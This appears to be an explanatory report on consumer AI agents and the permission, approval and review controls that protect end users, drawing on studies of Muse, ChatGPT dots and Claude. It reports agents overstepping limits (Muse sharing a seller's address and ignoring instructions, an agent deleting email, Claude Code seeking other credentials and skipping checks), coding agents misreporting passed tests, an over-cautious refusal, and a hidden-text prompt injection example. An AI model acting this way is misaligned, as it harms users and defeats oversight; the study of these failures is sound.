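# Protections for people who use AI agents built by others

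## Who the end user is and which controls reach them

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as clicking, sending or buying, to complete a task. In a briefing on Mondaq, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz breaks the process into three parts: the system interprets an open-ended instruction, plans how to reach the goal, and calls other tools or systems to carry out the steps. A chatbot that only answers questions can mislead its user, but software that can call tools can also spend the user's money, write to strangers in the user's name or delete the user's files.

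Most people who use agents did not build them. The end user is the person an agent acts for, who neither built it nor has staff to configure it. A company that deploys an agent can test it first, write its rules and read its logs. An end user gets the controls the builder chose to include: permissions (stored settings that say what the agent may access or do), requests for approval (a yes or no to a particular action), and a way to stop the agent. Other protections come from the operating system, the bank and the law, often without the user knowing.

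The consumer market grew fast in the autumn of 2026. Meta released Muse, a personal assistant that works through its user's email, accounts and cards, in the United States on 8 September. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) cites an estimate by the measurement firm Sensor Tower of 10.2 million US downloads in the first 40 days, and Infobae's *Muse, la IA de Meta, llega a México para hacer tareas* (2026) gives a worldwide total of 10.9 million. Downloads overstate use, since Sensor Tower estimated that 30% of new US users come back after a week, and Meta has disclosed that around a quarter of people with Muse accounts return each day, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*.

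OpenAI launched a rival, always-on assistants called dots, on 29 September and opened them to subscribers of its cheaper ChatGPT Plus plan on 2 December, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). It has not published a count of dots users comparable to Meta's. In September it claimed 35 million weekly users, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push*, but that figure is for Codex and ChatGPT Work, which programmers and office staff also use. None of these figures measures how many adults let an agent act in their own accounts.

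### The parties behind one product

The builder is the company or developer that makes the agent product. The model provider trains the language model inside it, and may be a different firm. The platform is the operating system, browser, app store or website that the agent acts on or through.

Meta both builds Muse and provides its model, but a single purchase still involves three other companies besides the buyer's bank. When an American orders something through Muse on an iPhone, Apple supplies the operating system, the shop supplies the website, and Stripe supplies a one-time card number through its Link wallet, as Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes.

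Businesses also differ in whether they accept AI agents. The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026) reports that Meta has signed agreements in Britain with Marks & Spencer, Currys, Sainsbury's and easyJet, and that Muse uses a company's ordinary website where the company offers no connector. (A connector is a link that gives the agent access to an outside account or service, usually with permission the user can withdraw.) The restaurant-booking service Resy, however, has made clear that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. Customers can therefore lose an account for using a tool that its builder encouraged them to use.

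Each of these companies controls a different enforcement point, a place in the system where it can stop an action before the action takes effect. Apple can bar an app from reading other apps' notifications on an iPhone, but it cannot control what Muse does on Meta's servers. A payment firm can decline a charge but cannot stop an agent from sending an email.

### Where the agent runs and whose login it uses

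A browser extension adds an agent to the browser a person already has. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes ChatGPT opening beside the page in Chrome, where it can change filters or fill out a form. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome is a similar product. The model runs on the provider's servers, but the agent clicks within the user's own browser and sessions, so it may be working in a browser that is logged in to her bank.

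An agentic browser has an agent built into it. The ChatGPT desktop app contains such a browser, which runs on the user's computer. The user signs in on each site, and the agent asks before using a new website unless the user has already allowed that site or chosen a looser setting. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* advises people to check which account is active before they let ChatGPT continue. This matters to anyone who shares a computer or uses both work and private accounts.

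A chatbot with connectors may not need a browser. It runs in the provider's data centre and reaches an inbox or calendar through the service's own programming interface. The user typically logs in once at the service, which then gives the chatbot a revocable key instead of the password. The key determines what the chatbot can reach, and it can allow reading mail without allowing sending it.

Cloud assistants such as Muse and dots run on their own computer in the builder's data centre and keep working after the user closes the app. They combine connectors to other apps (over 4,000 in the case of dots, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI's Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026)) with a browser on that remote computer. The remote browser does not access the user's open tabs, history or saved passwords, as Notebookcheck points out of ChatGPT's version, but when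 the user logs in to an account for the agent, that session runs under their login on a machine they cannot see. Cloud agents can also reach data on the user's own devices. Reuters, working with staff at the messaging service Signal and the AI Now Institute, got Muse to retrieve Signal messages on an Android phone through the notification access it had obtained at setup.

The user of a self-hosted agent installs the software on her own machine, connects it to a model and chooses which accounts it can access. OpenClaw is the best-known example. Among end users, she is the closest to a developer, but she usually lacks a developer's habits and staff. Expertise doesn't guarantee safety either. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, posted that an OpenClaw agent had deleted some of her data after she gave it access to her email.

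### One task, step by step

Suppose a user in Leeds tells her cloud assistant to book the cheapest return to London on Friday and to spend no more than £80. The controls in this example exist in current products, though no single product has all of them.

Some safeguards are in place before the task begins. By default, the agent in ChatGPT's cloud browser asks before opening each new site, so she must approve the rail company's. She may also have set a standing rule, which is a permission (allow, ask or never) fixed in advance for a whole class of actions. The £80 limit is only a sentence in the conversation. The model will probably follow it, but nothing outside the model enforces it. Similarly, Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* warns that telling a dot to keep something private does not restrict what it can access.

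The rail site then requires a login. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that a second model first checks the sign-in request for signs of phishing, and that the user can inspect the address and the live site. Her typing goes directly to the remote browser, and the acting model can't see it. The session persists for later tasks until it expires, so if it is still active next month, the agent can use the site again without her approving another login.

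The next point of danger is when the agent reads a page, which may contain a prompt injection. This is an instruction hidden in content the agent reads, which it may follow as if it came from the user. Prompt injection works because a language model receives both the user's request and the web page as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell instructions from other content. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* gives the example of a user who asks the agent to draft replies to meeting requests in her inbox. One email, apparently from a vendor, contains white text on a white background that directs the agent to first forward every message containing the word "confidential" to an outside address. The user sees nothing wrong while she waits for her drafts. In the London example, similar text in an advertisement on a fare-comparison page could send the agent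 to a fake checkout.

Anthropic argues that browser agents are especially exposed because any page, advertisement or embedded document can carry hidden commands, and because an agent that can click, download and fill in forms gives an attacker many ways to do harm. Builders respond by training the model on simulated attacks, rewarding it when it refuses, and by running classifiers, which are smaller programs that scan incoming content for hidden commands. For Claude Opus 4.5, its November 2025 model, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of about 1% for an automated attacker given 100 attempts in each test environment, and still called the risk meaningful. Anthropic ran that test itself, and newer models have since replaced Opus 4.5, so the figure is out of date. OpenAI has given a similar caveat more recently. In December 2026, Xcelcor found that OpenAI was telling users of dots, on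 its help pages, that its defences reduce the risk but "do not eliminate it".

A page can also mislead without any attacker. The cheapest fare may leave from another station or be valid only with a railcard.

Before the agent presses "buy", an automatic reviewer can decide whether the action proceeds, is blocked or goes to the user. The reviewer is a model or program separate from the acting model. Muse has one, called Sentinel, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists a separate check. The user may then see a request for approval. Letting the agent onto the site does not authorise the booking; in ChatGPT's cloud browser, Notebookcheck notes, bookings and payments each need their own confirmation. The request gives her a chance to notice that the ticket costs £95, if it shows the full price.

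A bank or payment firm can limit an agent's payments independently of the agent's builder. It can do this with a payment mandate, an authority to pay that it limits by amount, payee or time. Under an £80 mandate, a £95 charge fails whatever the model has concluded about the user's wishes. Among other payment controls, the one-time card that Link creates for Muse hides the user's real card details, and ChatGPT Wallet requires the user's approval and a biometric check. However, a dot can also make approved purchases outside that wallet, using a card already saved on the merchant's site.

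Afterwards she can check what the agent did in Muse's audit trail or in the Activity view for dots, which lists the steps of each task. If the ticket is wrong, any refund depends on the rail company's rules, and an agent's report that it has requested one does not mean the money has been returned. To end the session on the rail site, she must clear that site's data in ChatGPT's settings, because she cannot sign the agent out from the website.

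### Four ways the user is harmed

Overreach is an action that goes beyond what the user asked for, whether or not anyone attacked the agent. A Meta employee reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission, and the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* describes a seller who learned that the agent had given a buyer his home address. In prompt injection, someone uses hidden text to take over the agent's access. Flawed or malicious software harms the user through the product itself, for example when an agent invents a transaction, leaks one customer's data to another or was built to steal. An agent may also serve its supplier's interests at the user's expense, for instance by favouring a shop that pays the supplier a commission.

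The evidence for these is uneven. Mint's *OpenAI's Dots can act on your behalf* reports that OpenAI's own testing of dots found some overreach of moderate severity and no severe breaches. Meta employees have received messages containing bank balances that were not theirs. Meta says that the model invented many such messages and that the company has dealt with them, but Reuters could not establish whether the data were real. On supplier interests, the evidence so far shows little more than a motive. Meta told Axios at the launch that it was exploring commerce revenue, and Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter, reports that Mark Zuckerberg wants a percentage of purchases made through Muse. Neither report shows that Muse steers anyone's shopping.

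### What a developer team has and a consumer lacks

OpenAI has described how it runs persistent agents like OpenClaw internally. It uses trusted control services outside the agent, a sandbox (a closed environment that limits what the software can access), automatic review, a separate identity for the agent, and monitoring of the agent's actions. Consumers may benefit from versions of several of these controls, but they do not operate them.

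| | Developer team | Consumer |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | Test accounts with dummy data | Real accounts, from the first task |
| Isolation | A sandbox the team configures | A cloud machine the builder configures, or her own computer |
| Rules | Limits enforced outside the agent | The settings on offer, plus instructions in the chat |
| Records | Full logs the team can search | An activity list in the app |
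| Policy | An administrator sets it for everyone | Each user finds and sets her own |
| Stopping | The team withdraws the agent's credentials | A pause button, and accounts to disconnect one by one |

The consumer fares best in the isolation row. A dedicated machine in Meta's or OpenAI's data centre is probably better protected than anything she would set up at home, and it takes her no effort. But she has to take its quality on trust, because the builder ran most of the tests she can read about.

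The gap between company users and individual subscribers is clearest in policy, because both can be using the same product. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a company's administrator could decide which roles had access to dots during a preview that ran to 18 November 2026, and can still opt the whole workspace out. Plus subscribers have no administrator. Xcelcor advises them to begin with a site where a mistake would do little harm, which in effect means using a low-stakes account in place of the test account they don't have.

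Her records are also less complete. The Activity view lists what a dot did, but OpenAI says that users "currently cannot view, delete, or directly modify individual dot memories", so she can't check what it has stored about her or correct an individual error. A developer team would treat a bad action as a fault to trace and fix, but Muse's terms of service hold the user responsible for what the agent does.

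## What permission settings let a user allow, limit or refuse

Permissions appear to most users as a short menu (allow, ask or block) for an app, a website or a type of action. Unlike an instruction in the chat, a permission can serve as a rule that another part of the system checks each action against.

A permission depends on three steps: the user states what she wants (specification), the system turns her statement into an internal rule (derivation), and something checks each action against that rule and stops the ones that break it (enforcement). Each step can fail while the others work. For example, a seller may want an agent to answer buyers without giving out her address. If the menu offers only "always" and "never", she can't specify that. If she can, the system may still store a looser rule than she meant. Even an exact rule achieves little if only the agent's own good behaviour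 enforces it.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) uses these steps to compare 21 proposed systems: eight from peer-reviewed papers, 12 from preprints and one open-source program. It leaves out designs that apply a single policy to every customer, because people want different things. For example, a rule that lets passport details go only to recognised airlines would obstruct a traveller who uses a specialist booking service, and would share too much for someone who never wants those details sent.

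### Stating a permission

Six of the 21 systems accept instructions in ordinary language, so the seller could write "don't give a buyer my address until I say yes". She needs no training and can express almost any wish this way, but her sentence leaves unclear whether the name of her building counts as her address.

Five systems offer fixed choices, often "always", "once" and "never", like a phone's permission prompts. Users can answer quickly, but they can choose only from the options the designer included, and "always" may allow more than they realize.

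Two systems use structured rules, which let a user combine actions with conditions. For example, a rule might let the agent send a message if the recipient is in the user's contacts, or accept an offer if the price is at least $80. These rules are precise, but writing them can require learning JSON, a data format that programmers use, or a small special-purpose language. Another system, AgentSpec, lets users write the policy as program code, which very few consumers could do.

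Three systems use security labels, which mark data as private or public and stop private data from reaching public destinations. In practice the user can often label her own request but has no say over the labels on outside data and tools. The remaining five systems ask her for nothing and work out a policy from her task. (The groups add up to 22 because one system, AC4A, accepts both ordinary language and fixed choices.)

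### Turning the statement into a rule

Nine systems apply the user's choice directly as the internal rule, which Michael and Roesner call exact derivation. Two others use a fixed procedure to translate the choice into a rule, so the same choice always produces the same rule.

In four systems, a language model turns what the seller wrote into a rule. Her sentence might become a rule that blocks any message containing her street and house number. That is a reasonable translation, but it would still let through a map link to that address.

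Seven systems have a model predict the rule from the user's request or its context, even if she has said nothing about permissions. "Sell my keyboard" plausibly implies that the agent may answer buyers, but a model could also infer that the agent may tell them where to collect it. Prediction saves the most effort but gives the user the least control, since she may never learn which rule the model predicted. Two of the proposals also adjust the policy each time she allows or denies an action, so her approval for one buyer can become the policy for the next, and they give her no way to prevent or undo the change.

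### Enforcing the rule

Some systems use a language model to enforce their rules. The model either checks whether a proposed action complies or writes code to do so. It can recognise an address written in an unusual way, but it can also give different answers to the same question. Text planted by an attacker may influence it, just as it may influence the model that runs the agent.

Deterministic enforcement always makes the same decision about the same action. Twelve of the 21 systems do this with ordinary program code. A check that bars payments above $80 will block a payment of $81 even if a web page has persuaded the agent to make it. But the code detects only what its rule describes. A rule that blocks outgoing messages containing "14 Elm Street" will let through a message that says "the red-brick block opposite the library". Michael and Roesner also class asking the user as deterministic,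 because no model makes the decision, but this protection depends on the user paying attention.

### Progent, AC4A and MiniScope

Progent applies the user's structured rules exactly as written, through a program that does not rely on AI. The user also chooses among three responses for when the agent breaks a rule. The seller's rule might name the tool that sends messages, set a condition on their contents and specify what happens to a message that fails it. To write such a rule, she has to know which tools exist and what information each one takes.

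AC4A (Access Control for Agents) requires less of the user. She can describe a permission in words or pick one from a list, and a model can also predict what she would want. The system organises permissions by type of resource, such as a calendar or a mailbox. Its weak point is enforcement, because it relies on checking functions that the suppliers of outside tools provide, and those functions may themselves use AI. For example, if a shop supplied the tool for buying from it, the shop's own code would check whether the agent had exceeded its permission to buy.

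MiniScope follows the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task requires. The user makes permission choices like those on a phone, and the system calculates the smallest sufficient set of permissions by integer linear programming. In the basic form of this method, each possible permission *i* has a variable *x<sub>i</sub>* that equals 1 if the system grants it and 0 otherwise. The solver minimises the sum of all the *x<sub>i</sub>* while giving every step of the task the access it needs. For a summary of Friday's appointments, the system would grant permission to read the calendar but not to edit it.

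An ordinary program then enforces the result. But users can change permissions only between sessions, which doesn't help much when an agent runs for days. Least privilege also wouldn't protect the seller's address by itself, because selling a keyboard online requires permission to send messages, and the address would go out in a message.

### Low effort, formal rules and reliable enforcement

Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities in the 21 systems: low effort for the user, formal rules and deterministic enforcement. A formal rule uses a notation with an exact meaning, such as a logical language, so software can check it for errors before it takes effect. Twelve systems save the user effort, 11 have formal rules and 12 enforce deterministically, but Michael and Roesner conclude that none fully achieves all three.

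The paper names AC4A and Prudentia as the systems closest to meeting its requirements. Prudentia interrupts the user too often because it asks her to override its default policies on every request. AC4A lacks a worked-out formal notation, and the paper classifies its enforcement as not deterministic. The paper also lists another system, FORGE, as having ordinary-language input, formal rules and deterministic enforcement, but doesn't explain what it lacks. The general pattern is clear, but FORGE may be an exception to the claim that no system meets all the requirements.

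The three qualities are hard to combine because saving the user effort usually means letting a model interpret or guess what she wants, and a mistake there can make an otherwise precise rule wrong. A model could draft a formal rule and show it to her in plain English, and ordinary code could then enforce it. But the code would also enforce any mistake in the draft that she had failed to notice.

Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and only one, GAAP, treats the agent's provider as a possible threat. The other 20 were not designed with a provider whose interests conflict with the user's in mind, such as one that might earn a share of what a consumer buys through its assistant. These counts are based on the systems' designs and do not measure whether ordinary people can use the systems or how well they withstand attack.

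### Five products in mid-2026

In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents: the Claude chatbot, Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork, ChatGPT in chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The agents ran on Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-Mini. They set up each product with a new account, gave it access to a test Gmail account or a local folder where the product allowed this, and repeated tasks under each available setting. All five products are closed source, so the researchers could observe how the agents behaved but not their internal rules.

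The Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission. When researchers selected "Needs approval" for creating email drafts, Claude created one without asking. The browser's log showed that the software had marked the request as not needing approval. Asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt, but the log is stronger evidence than a model's explanation of its own behaviour. The researchers reproduced the result at least three times in June and July and told Anthropic on 2 July. They believed a language model was quietly reviewing some actions, and they found no way to turn this off except by removing Claude's access to the tool.

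An unsent draft does little harm, and they report no case of Claude sending an email unasked. More broadly, though, a user cannot rely on "Needs approval" to mean that Claude will ask her. Anthropic has since given its Chrome and Cowork users an openly labelled automatic mode, which also overrides the setting. Hartherz points out in *Claude*, a set-up note from the software firm makandra, that "Needs approval" counts as permission while automatic mode is on. A user who wants to refuse an action outright has to choose "Blocked".

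Hartherz also notes that linking a service in this way gives the connection full permissions. Someone who wants Claude only to read must block the writing and deleting tools in Claude's settings. The service would still accept a write, so Anthropic's software has to block it. In a company, an owner can set these limits for everyone who uses the connector, and individual employees cannot override them.

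ChatGPT's chat mode went to the other extreme. It asked for approval of every action that a permission covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to grant approval in advance. OpenAI has changed this. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels for connected apps, though not every account or app offers them all:

- "Always ask" requires approval before ChatGPT reads anything or makes a change.
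- "Allow read actions" lets it read freely and requires approval for changes.
- "Allow low-risk actions" lets it carry out whatever OpenAI classes as low-risk.
- "Allow all actions" removes the additional approval prompts for supported actions.

A user can set a default level and choose a different one for a particular connected account, so her work mailbox can have a stricter setting than her personal one. If she chooses the low-risk level, OpenAI decides which actions count as low-risk. It lists examples of actions that may need further review, including sending an email, deleting a file and making a purchase, but describes no way for her to reclassify an action.

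In ChatGPT's agent mode, which works through a remote browser, the researchers could not set any permissions. ChatGPT opened Gmail without asking permission, although it needed permission to reach the same mailbox in chat mode. The cloud browser that OpenAI now documents asks by default before opening each new site, as in the London ticket example. A builder's safety checks can also block actions that a user has allowed. ChatGPT refused to send one harmless test email because its wording resembled a prompt injection.

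Codex had a clearly labelled setting for automatic review, which was off by default. Once on, it applied to every tool in the session, so a user could not let automatic review approve file edits while keeping decisions about email for herself. In August 2026 the setting still covered a whole session (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.147.0*), and the new version made it easier to turn on by replacing three separate settings with one. OpenAI still has Codex ask the user some questions directly, such as whether it may operate another app on her computer.

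*The Writes Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) also describes a mode added to Codex that lets outside tools read without asking but requires approval before they change anything. The mode relies on labels that suppliers attach to their tools under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that agents use to find and call outside tools. Codex treats an unlabelled tool as one that writes, so a missing label only leads to an extra request for approval. A false label would be more dangerous, because a tool wrongly labelled read-only could make changes without approval.

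A user of Codex, a tool for programmers, can write her own policy for the reviewer in a local setting, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that, by default, the operating system keeps Codex off the network and stops it from writing outside its working folder. Michael and Roesner found this kind of deterministic enforcement rare in commercial products.

The general criticism of the products was that they made users choose between answering constant questions and relying on a reviewer they could barely see or control. ChatGPT's new permission levels for connected apps weaken that criticism. It still applies to Claude, because settings in one menu can cancel what the user chose in another. Claude Cowork also had a problem with withdrawing access to folders after the user had granted it.

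### Permissions for a whole website

A browser agent can work on any site the user can open, so users often grant it permissions site by site. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, a user of the browser extension can allow a single action, decline it, or choose "Always allow actions on this site". A settings page lists the approved sites, keeps a history and lets the user revoke any approval. Site permissions are among the easier ones to enforce because software can check a web address reliably.

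But permission for a single website can cover many different actions. On a webmail site it covers both reading messages and replying to them, and on Facebook it covers a great deal more. Anthropic therefore has Claude ask before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation, even on a site the user has chosen to always allow. Other actions, including purchases, creating accounts and permanent deletions, are prohibited whatever the user has chosen. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome Safely* also describes a blocklist for certain types of high-risk website.

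These prohibitions cannot all be equally reliable. Anthropic also bars Claude from following instructions it finds in emails or web pages, but the prohibition depends on the model recognising them as instructions, a weakness that prompt injection exploits.

A separate menu controls how often Claude asks for approval. Under "Manually approve", Claude asks before acting. Under "Automatically approve", it checks each action for safety and stops only when needed. "Skip all approvals" turns off both the questions and the automatic check. The automatic setting is the default in the newer side panel, which Anthropic is extending to all individual subscribers.

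In the older panel's manual mode, Claude first drew up a plan that named the websites it would visit and the approach it would take, and it needed fresh permission to depart from the plan. A user who approved the plan could see the list of sites and was granting access for one task. The newer panel has no such plan. The user decides action by action, and the broadest option covers the whole website.

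Anthropic's guide describes lists of permitted and forbidden sites only for administrators of company accounts. A private user can set a site to "allow" or "ask", decline a request, or revoke an approval, but the guide mentions no way for her to block a site in advance, such as her bank's.

Other web agents have similar gaps. Zhang and Wang (2026) surveyed 18 of them in *Towards Human-Centered Agent Authorization*. According to Michael and Roesner's summary, permissions lacked fine distinctions, and options for withdrawing access were sometimes missing or deceptive. Zhang and Wang also found that the authority that took effect in the system was broader than what users had authorised in a particular interaction. A keyboard sale in Toronto shows how such a gap can lead to a stranger arriving at someone's door.

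### What Matt Robb entered, permitted and expected

Matt Robb, who reviews technology on YouTube, let Muse manage his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day in late September 2026. Muse accepted a low offer for a keyboard, gave the buyer Robb's home address and arranged an evening pickup. According to TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*, the buyer drove half an hour to get there, but Robb was out. When the buyer wrote that he had arrived, he received the automatic reply "Yep, I'm here!" He waited about 20 minutes and left. Muse later apologized to him in Robb's name, and only then told Robb.

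Robb had entered the address himself so that buyers could collect their purchases. The Los Angeles Times reports that it was in his Marketplace profile, while SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* reports that it was in a template for replies to buyers. Either way, entering it does not mean he wanted it sent to anyone who made an offer.

The user had allowed Muse to send messages automatically. SMARTmania reports that Muse asked during set-up whether to allow this once or permanently, and he chose "Allow Always". He had first said that he never approved sharing the address or making the deal, and he mentioned the messaging permission after going through the records with Meta's staff. He still expected Muse to check with him before it accepted a particular offer.

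Muse appears to have inferred the rest. Politis' *Ένας αγοραστής στην πόρτα*, which relays reporting by the Guardian, says Muse later explained to Robb that it had taken the pickup address and the permission for automatic replies together as permission to send buyers the address, and that it had never asked for his consent. This explanation calls for the same caution as Claude's, because a model produced it after the event, but it fits what happened. The reports mention no permission to accept offers or to claim that Robb was at home.

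Meta's review found no breach of the privacy rules in force, according to SMARTmania. This can be true even if Robb never agreed to what happened. SiliconANGLE reports that Sentinel, Muse's automatic reviewer, checks whether existing policies authorise whatever leaves the user's virtual machine. If "Allow Always" created a policy covering every Marketplace message, a message containing the address would have matched it. Enforcement would then have worked as Meta designed it, but under a much broader rule than Robb had in mind. Robb says Meta has promised to explain the scope of that permission more clearly.

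Muse also failed to follow plain instructions, so clearer wording would not have been enough. After the incident, Robb told it to stop giving out his address and asked some friends to check whether it had stopped. Politis reports that Muse gave the address to five more people. The Los Angeles Times reports that, on another item, Muse suggested to a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set, and that Meta acknowledged the error. David Singleton, a Meta executive, said that in similar complaints the company had examined, Muse had followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. Robb maintains that it did not in his case.

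### Rules that would have prevented it

TechRadar quotes the rule Robb gave Muse that night: "Don't agree for pickup unless you check with me." If an enforceable version of that rule had already been in place, the buyer would have stayed at home. A fuller set of rules would have let Muse keep answering routine questions. The table compares such rules with the choice SMARTmania describes between one-time and permanent permission.

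| Rule | Could "once" or "always" express it? | What would enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about the item without asking me | Only along with every other message | A way to tell routine answers from commitments |
| Ask before sending my address | Only if he approved every message | A text search for the address, plus a model to catch paraphrases |
| Ask before accepting an offer, and never go below my minimum | Only if he approved every message, and he would have to check the price himself | A separate "accept" step with a price that a program can read |
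| Ask before agreeing a pickup time | Only if he approved every message | A separate booking step, or a model that reads the conversation |
| Never claim that I am at home | No | A model, or reply templates that leave his whereabouts out |

Meta told Axios at the launch that users can separate reading from writing and limit a permission to a task, a service, a transaction or a period of time. Most of those limits would not have helped Robb, who needed a limit on what Muse could write in a message. A permission limited to Marketplace for one day would have allowed everything that Muse did. Separating reading from writing would not have distinguished one reply to the buyer from another, because every reply counts as writing. A limit to one transaction would have helped only if it made Muse check with Robb about each new offer.

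The address rule is the easiest to build. A structured rule like Progent's could hold back any message that contains the stored address and ask the user whether to send it. A minimum price is harder to enforce because sellers accept offers in chat with ordinary sentences, and a program cannot reliably tell "$60 works" from a remark about somebody else's price. Meta is unusually well placed to solve this because it runs Marketplace and Messenger as well as Muse. It could make accepting an offer a separate action with the price attached, and a simple program could compare that price with the seller's minimum.

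Until such controls exist, a seller's best protection is to keep the address out of her profile and reply templates and send it herself once she has agreed to the sale. This works only if the agent cannot find the address elsewhere, such as in her email. Robb went further and disconnected Muse from most of his apps. The one-time permission might also have prevented the visit if he had read each message before approving it.

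## Whether approving each action protects the user

An agent that asks before every action looks safe, because nothing happens until the user says yes. As Robb's messages showed, though, the protection depends on what she does with each request. The argument for approval rests on four premises:

1. The user sees the action before it takes effect.
2. She understands what it will do.
3. She compares it with the task she set, and refuses if it goes further.
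4. When she refuses, the agent obeys.

If any of these fails, an agent that asks every time can still overreach.

### Seeing and understanding the action

Telling an agent to ask before acting does not guarantee that it will. Yan (2026) recounts in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that Summer Yue had instructed her OpenClaw agent to "confirm before acting", and it began deleting her messages anyway. Her instruction worked only if the model followed it, whereas a proper approval step is built into the software around the model and blocks the action until the user answers. Even then, a product may skip the step, as Claude did when it created an email draft without asking under the "Needs approval" setting.

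When the agent asks for approval also affects what the user sees. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in its details. For example, a user could approve the plan "Find the cheapest train on Friday and buy a ticket," and the agent could still enter the wrong date.

According to *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), supervising a web agent helped somewhat, but people concentrated on the path the agent had chosen and noticed less of the surrounding page. They were more likely to miss manipulative defaults and hidden terms because they were busy working out what the agent was going to do.

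In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested people who could see nearly everything their agent did. The agent, Magentic-UI, displays its plan, each action and screenshots of the browser, and asks for approval before irreversible steps. Twelve employees of a large technology firm, all familiar with agents, ran three tasks at once. Among attempts that neither ran out of time nor hit technical faults, the result was wrong in one of nine attempts to put a pizza in a cart, five of ten attempts to list a site's tuna appetisers, and ten of twelve attempts to compare annual aquarium passes with day tickets. The pizza order also included garlic puffs and fries. In the failed attempt, the log recorded three items and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

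The researchers then designed a display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a final study, also of twelve people, participants found errors faster with this display, but their accuracy hardly improved (a standardised difference of 0.18, usually considered small). When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right (0.85, a large difference). With only twelve participants, these estimates are rough.

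Requests in technical language are even harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effect on the files (some reports fall into both groups). A request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script. Consumers usually see plainer wording, but "submit this form" is just as uninformative if the form also starts a subscription.

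An agent's description of an action is a poor substitute for seeing the action itself. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares coding agents' reports with logs of what they did. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven, and some claimed that all tests had passed when the log contained no test run. If a product lets the agent describe its own action in an approval request, the description may have similar omissions or false claims.

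### What a refusal stops

Software can reliably block the specific action a user has refused, but the agent still has its task and will often try something else. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for alternatives after a denial. If the user in Leeds refuses a £95 ticket, the agent may helpfully look for a later train, but it may also try to buy the same ticket from a reseller.

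Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, trying to get around obstacles. One agent hit a login error and began searching for other credentials. Another failed a safety check and retried with an option that skips the check. Neither agent was disobeying a user who had clicked "deny".

In auto mode, an automatic reviewer approves or blocks actions in place of the user. When it blocks one, it tells Claude to find a safer path and not to work around the block, which is another instruction the model may fail to follow. The software also sets a firmer limit by stopping Claude and asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The software running a consumer agent could likewise count the user's refusals and stop the agent after a set number.

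### Yan's simulated day

Yan's experiment addresses the remaining premise, that the user compares each action with her task. All participants saw the same plain-language descriptions, and the simulated assistant obeyed every refusal, so anyone who approved an overreaching action had a fair chance to stop it.

On 4 and 5 August 2026, Yan recruited American adults through the testing service UserTesting, excluding people who worked in the software industry, and paid each participant $10. After Yan applied exclusion criteria set in advance, 113 people remained. They supervised an assistant through a scripted day of sorting email, getting to the airport and finishing trip plans. The study, including questions before and after the simulated day, took about 11 minutes on average. The day included 18 actions, of which the task required 11, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven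 were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

Participants used one of three designs:

- **Approve everything:** they allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automatic review:** a model, Claude Sonnet 5, had sorted the actions before the study. Eight ran automatically and ten went to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach.
- **Own standing rules:** they first chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions outside these categories ran automatically.

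(Yan also built a program that sorts real tools into such categories, but the participants did not use it.)

| | Approve everything | Automatic review | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% (97 of 245) |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

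People who wrote their own rules blocked the smallest share of overreaching actions. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than that of people with automatic review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. It amounts to about 1.4 more unblocked overreaching actions per person among those who wrote their own rules.

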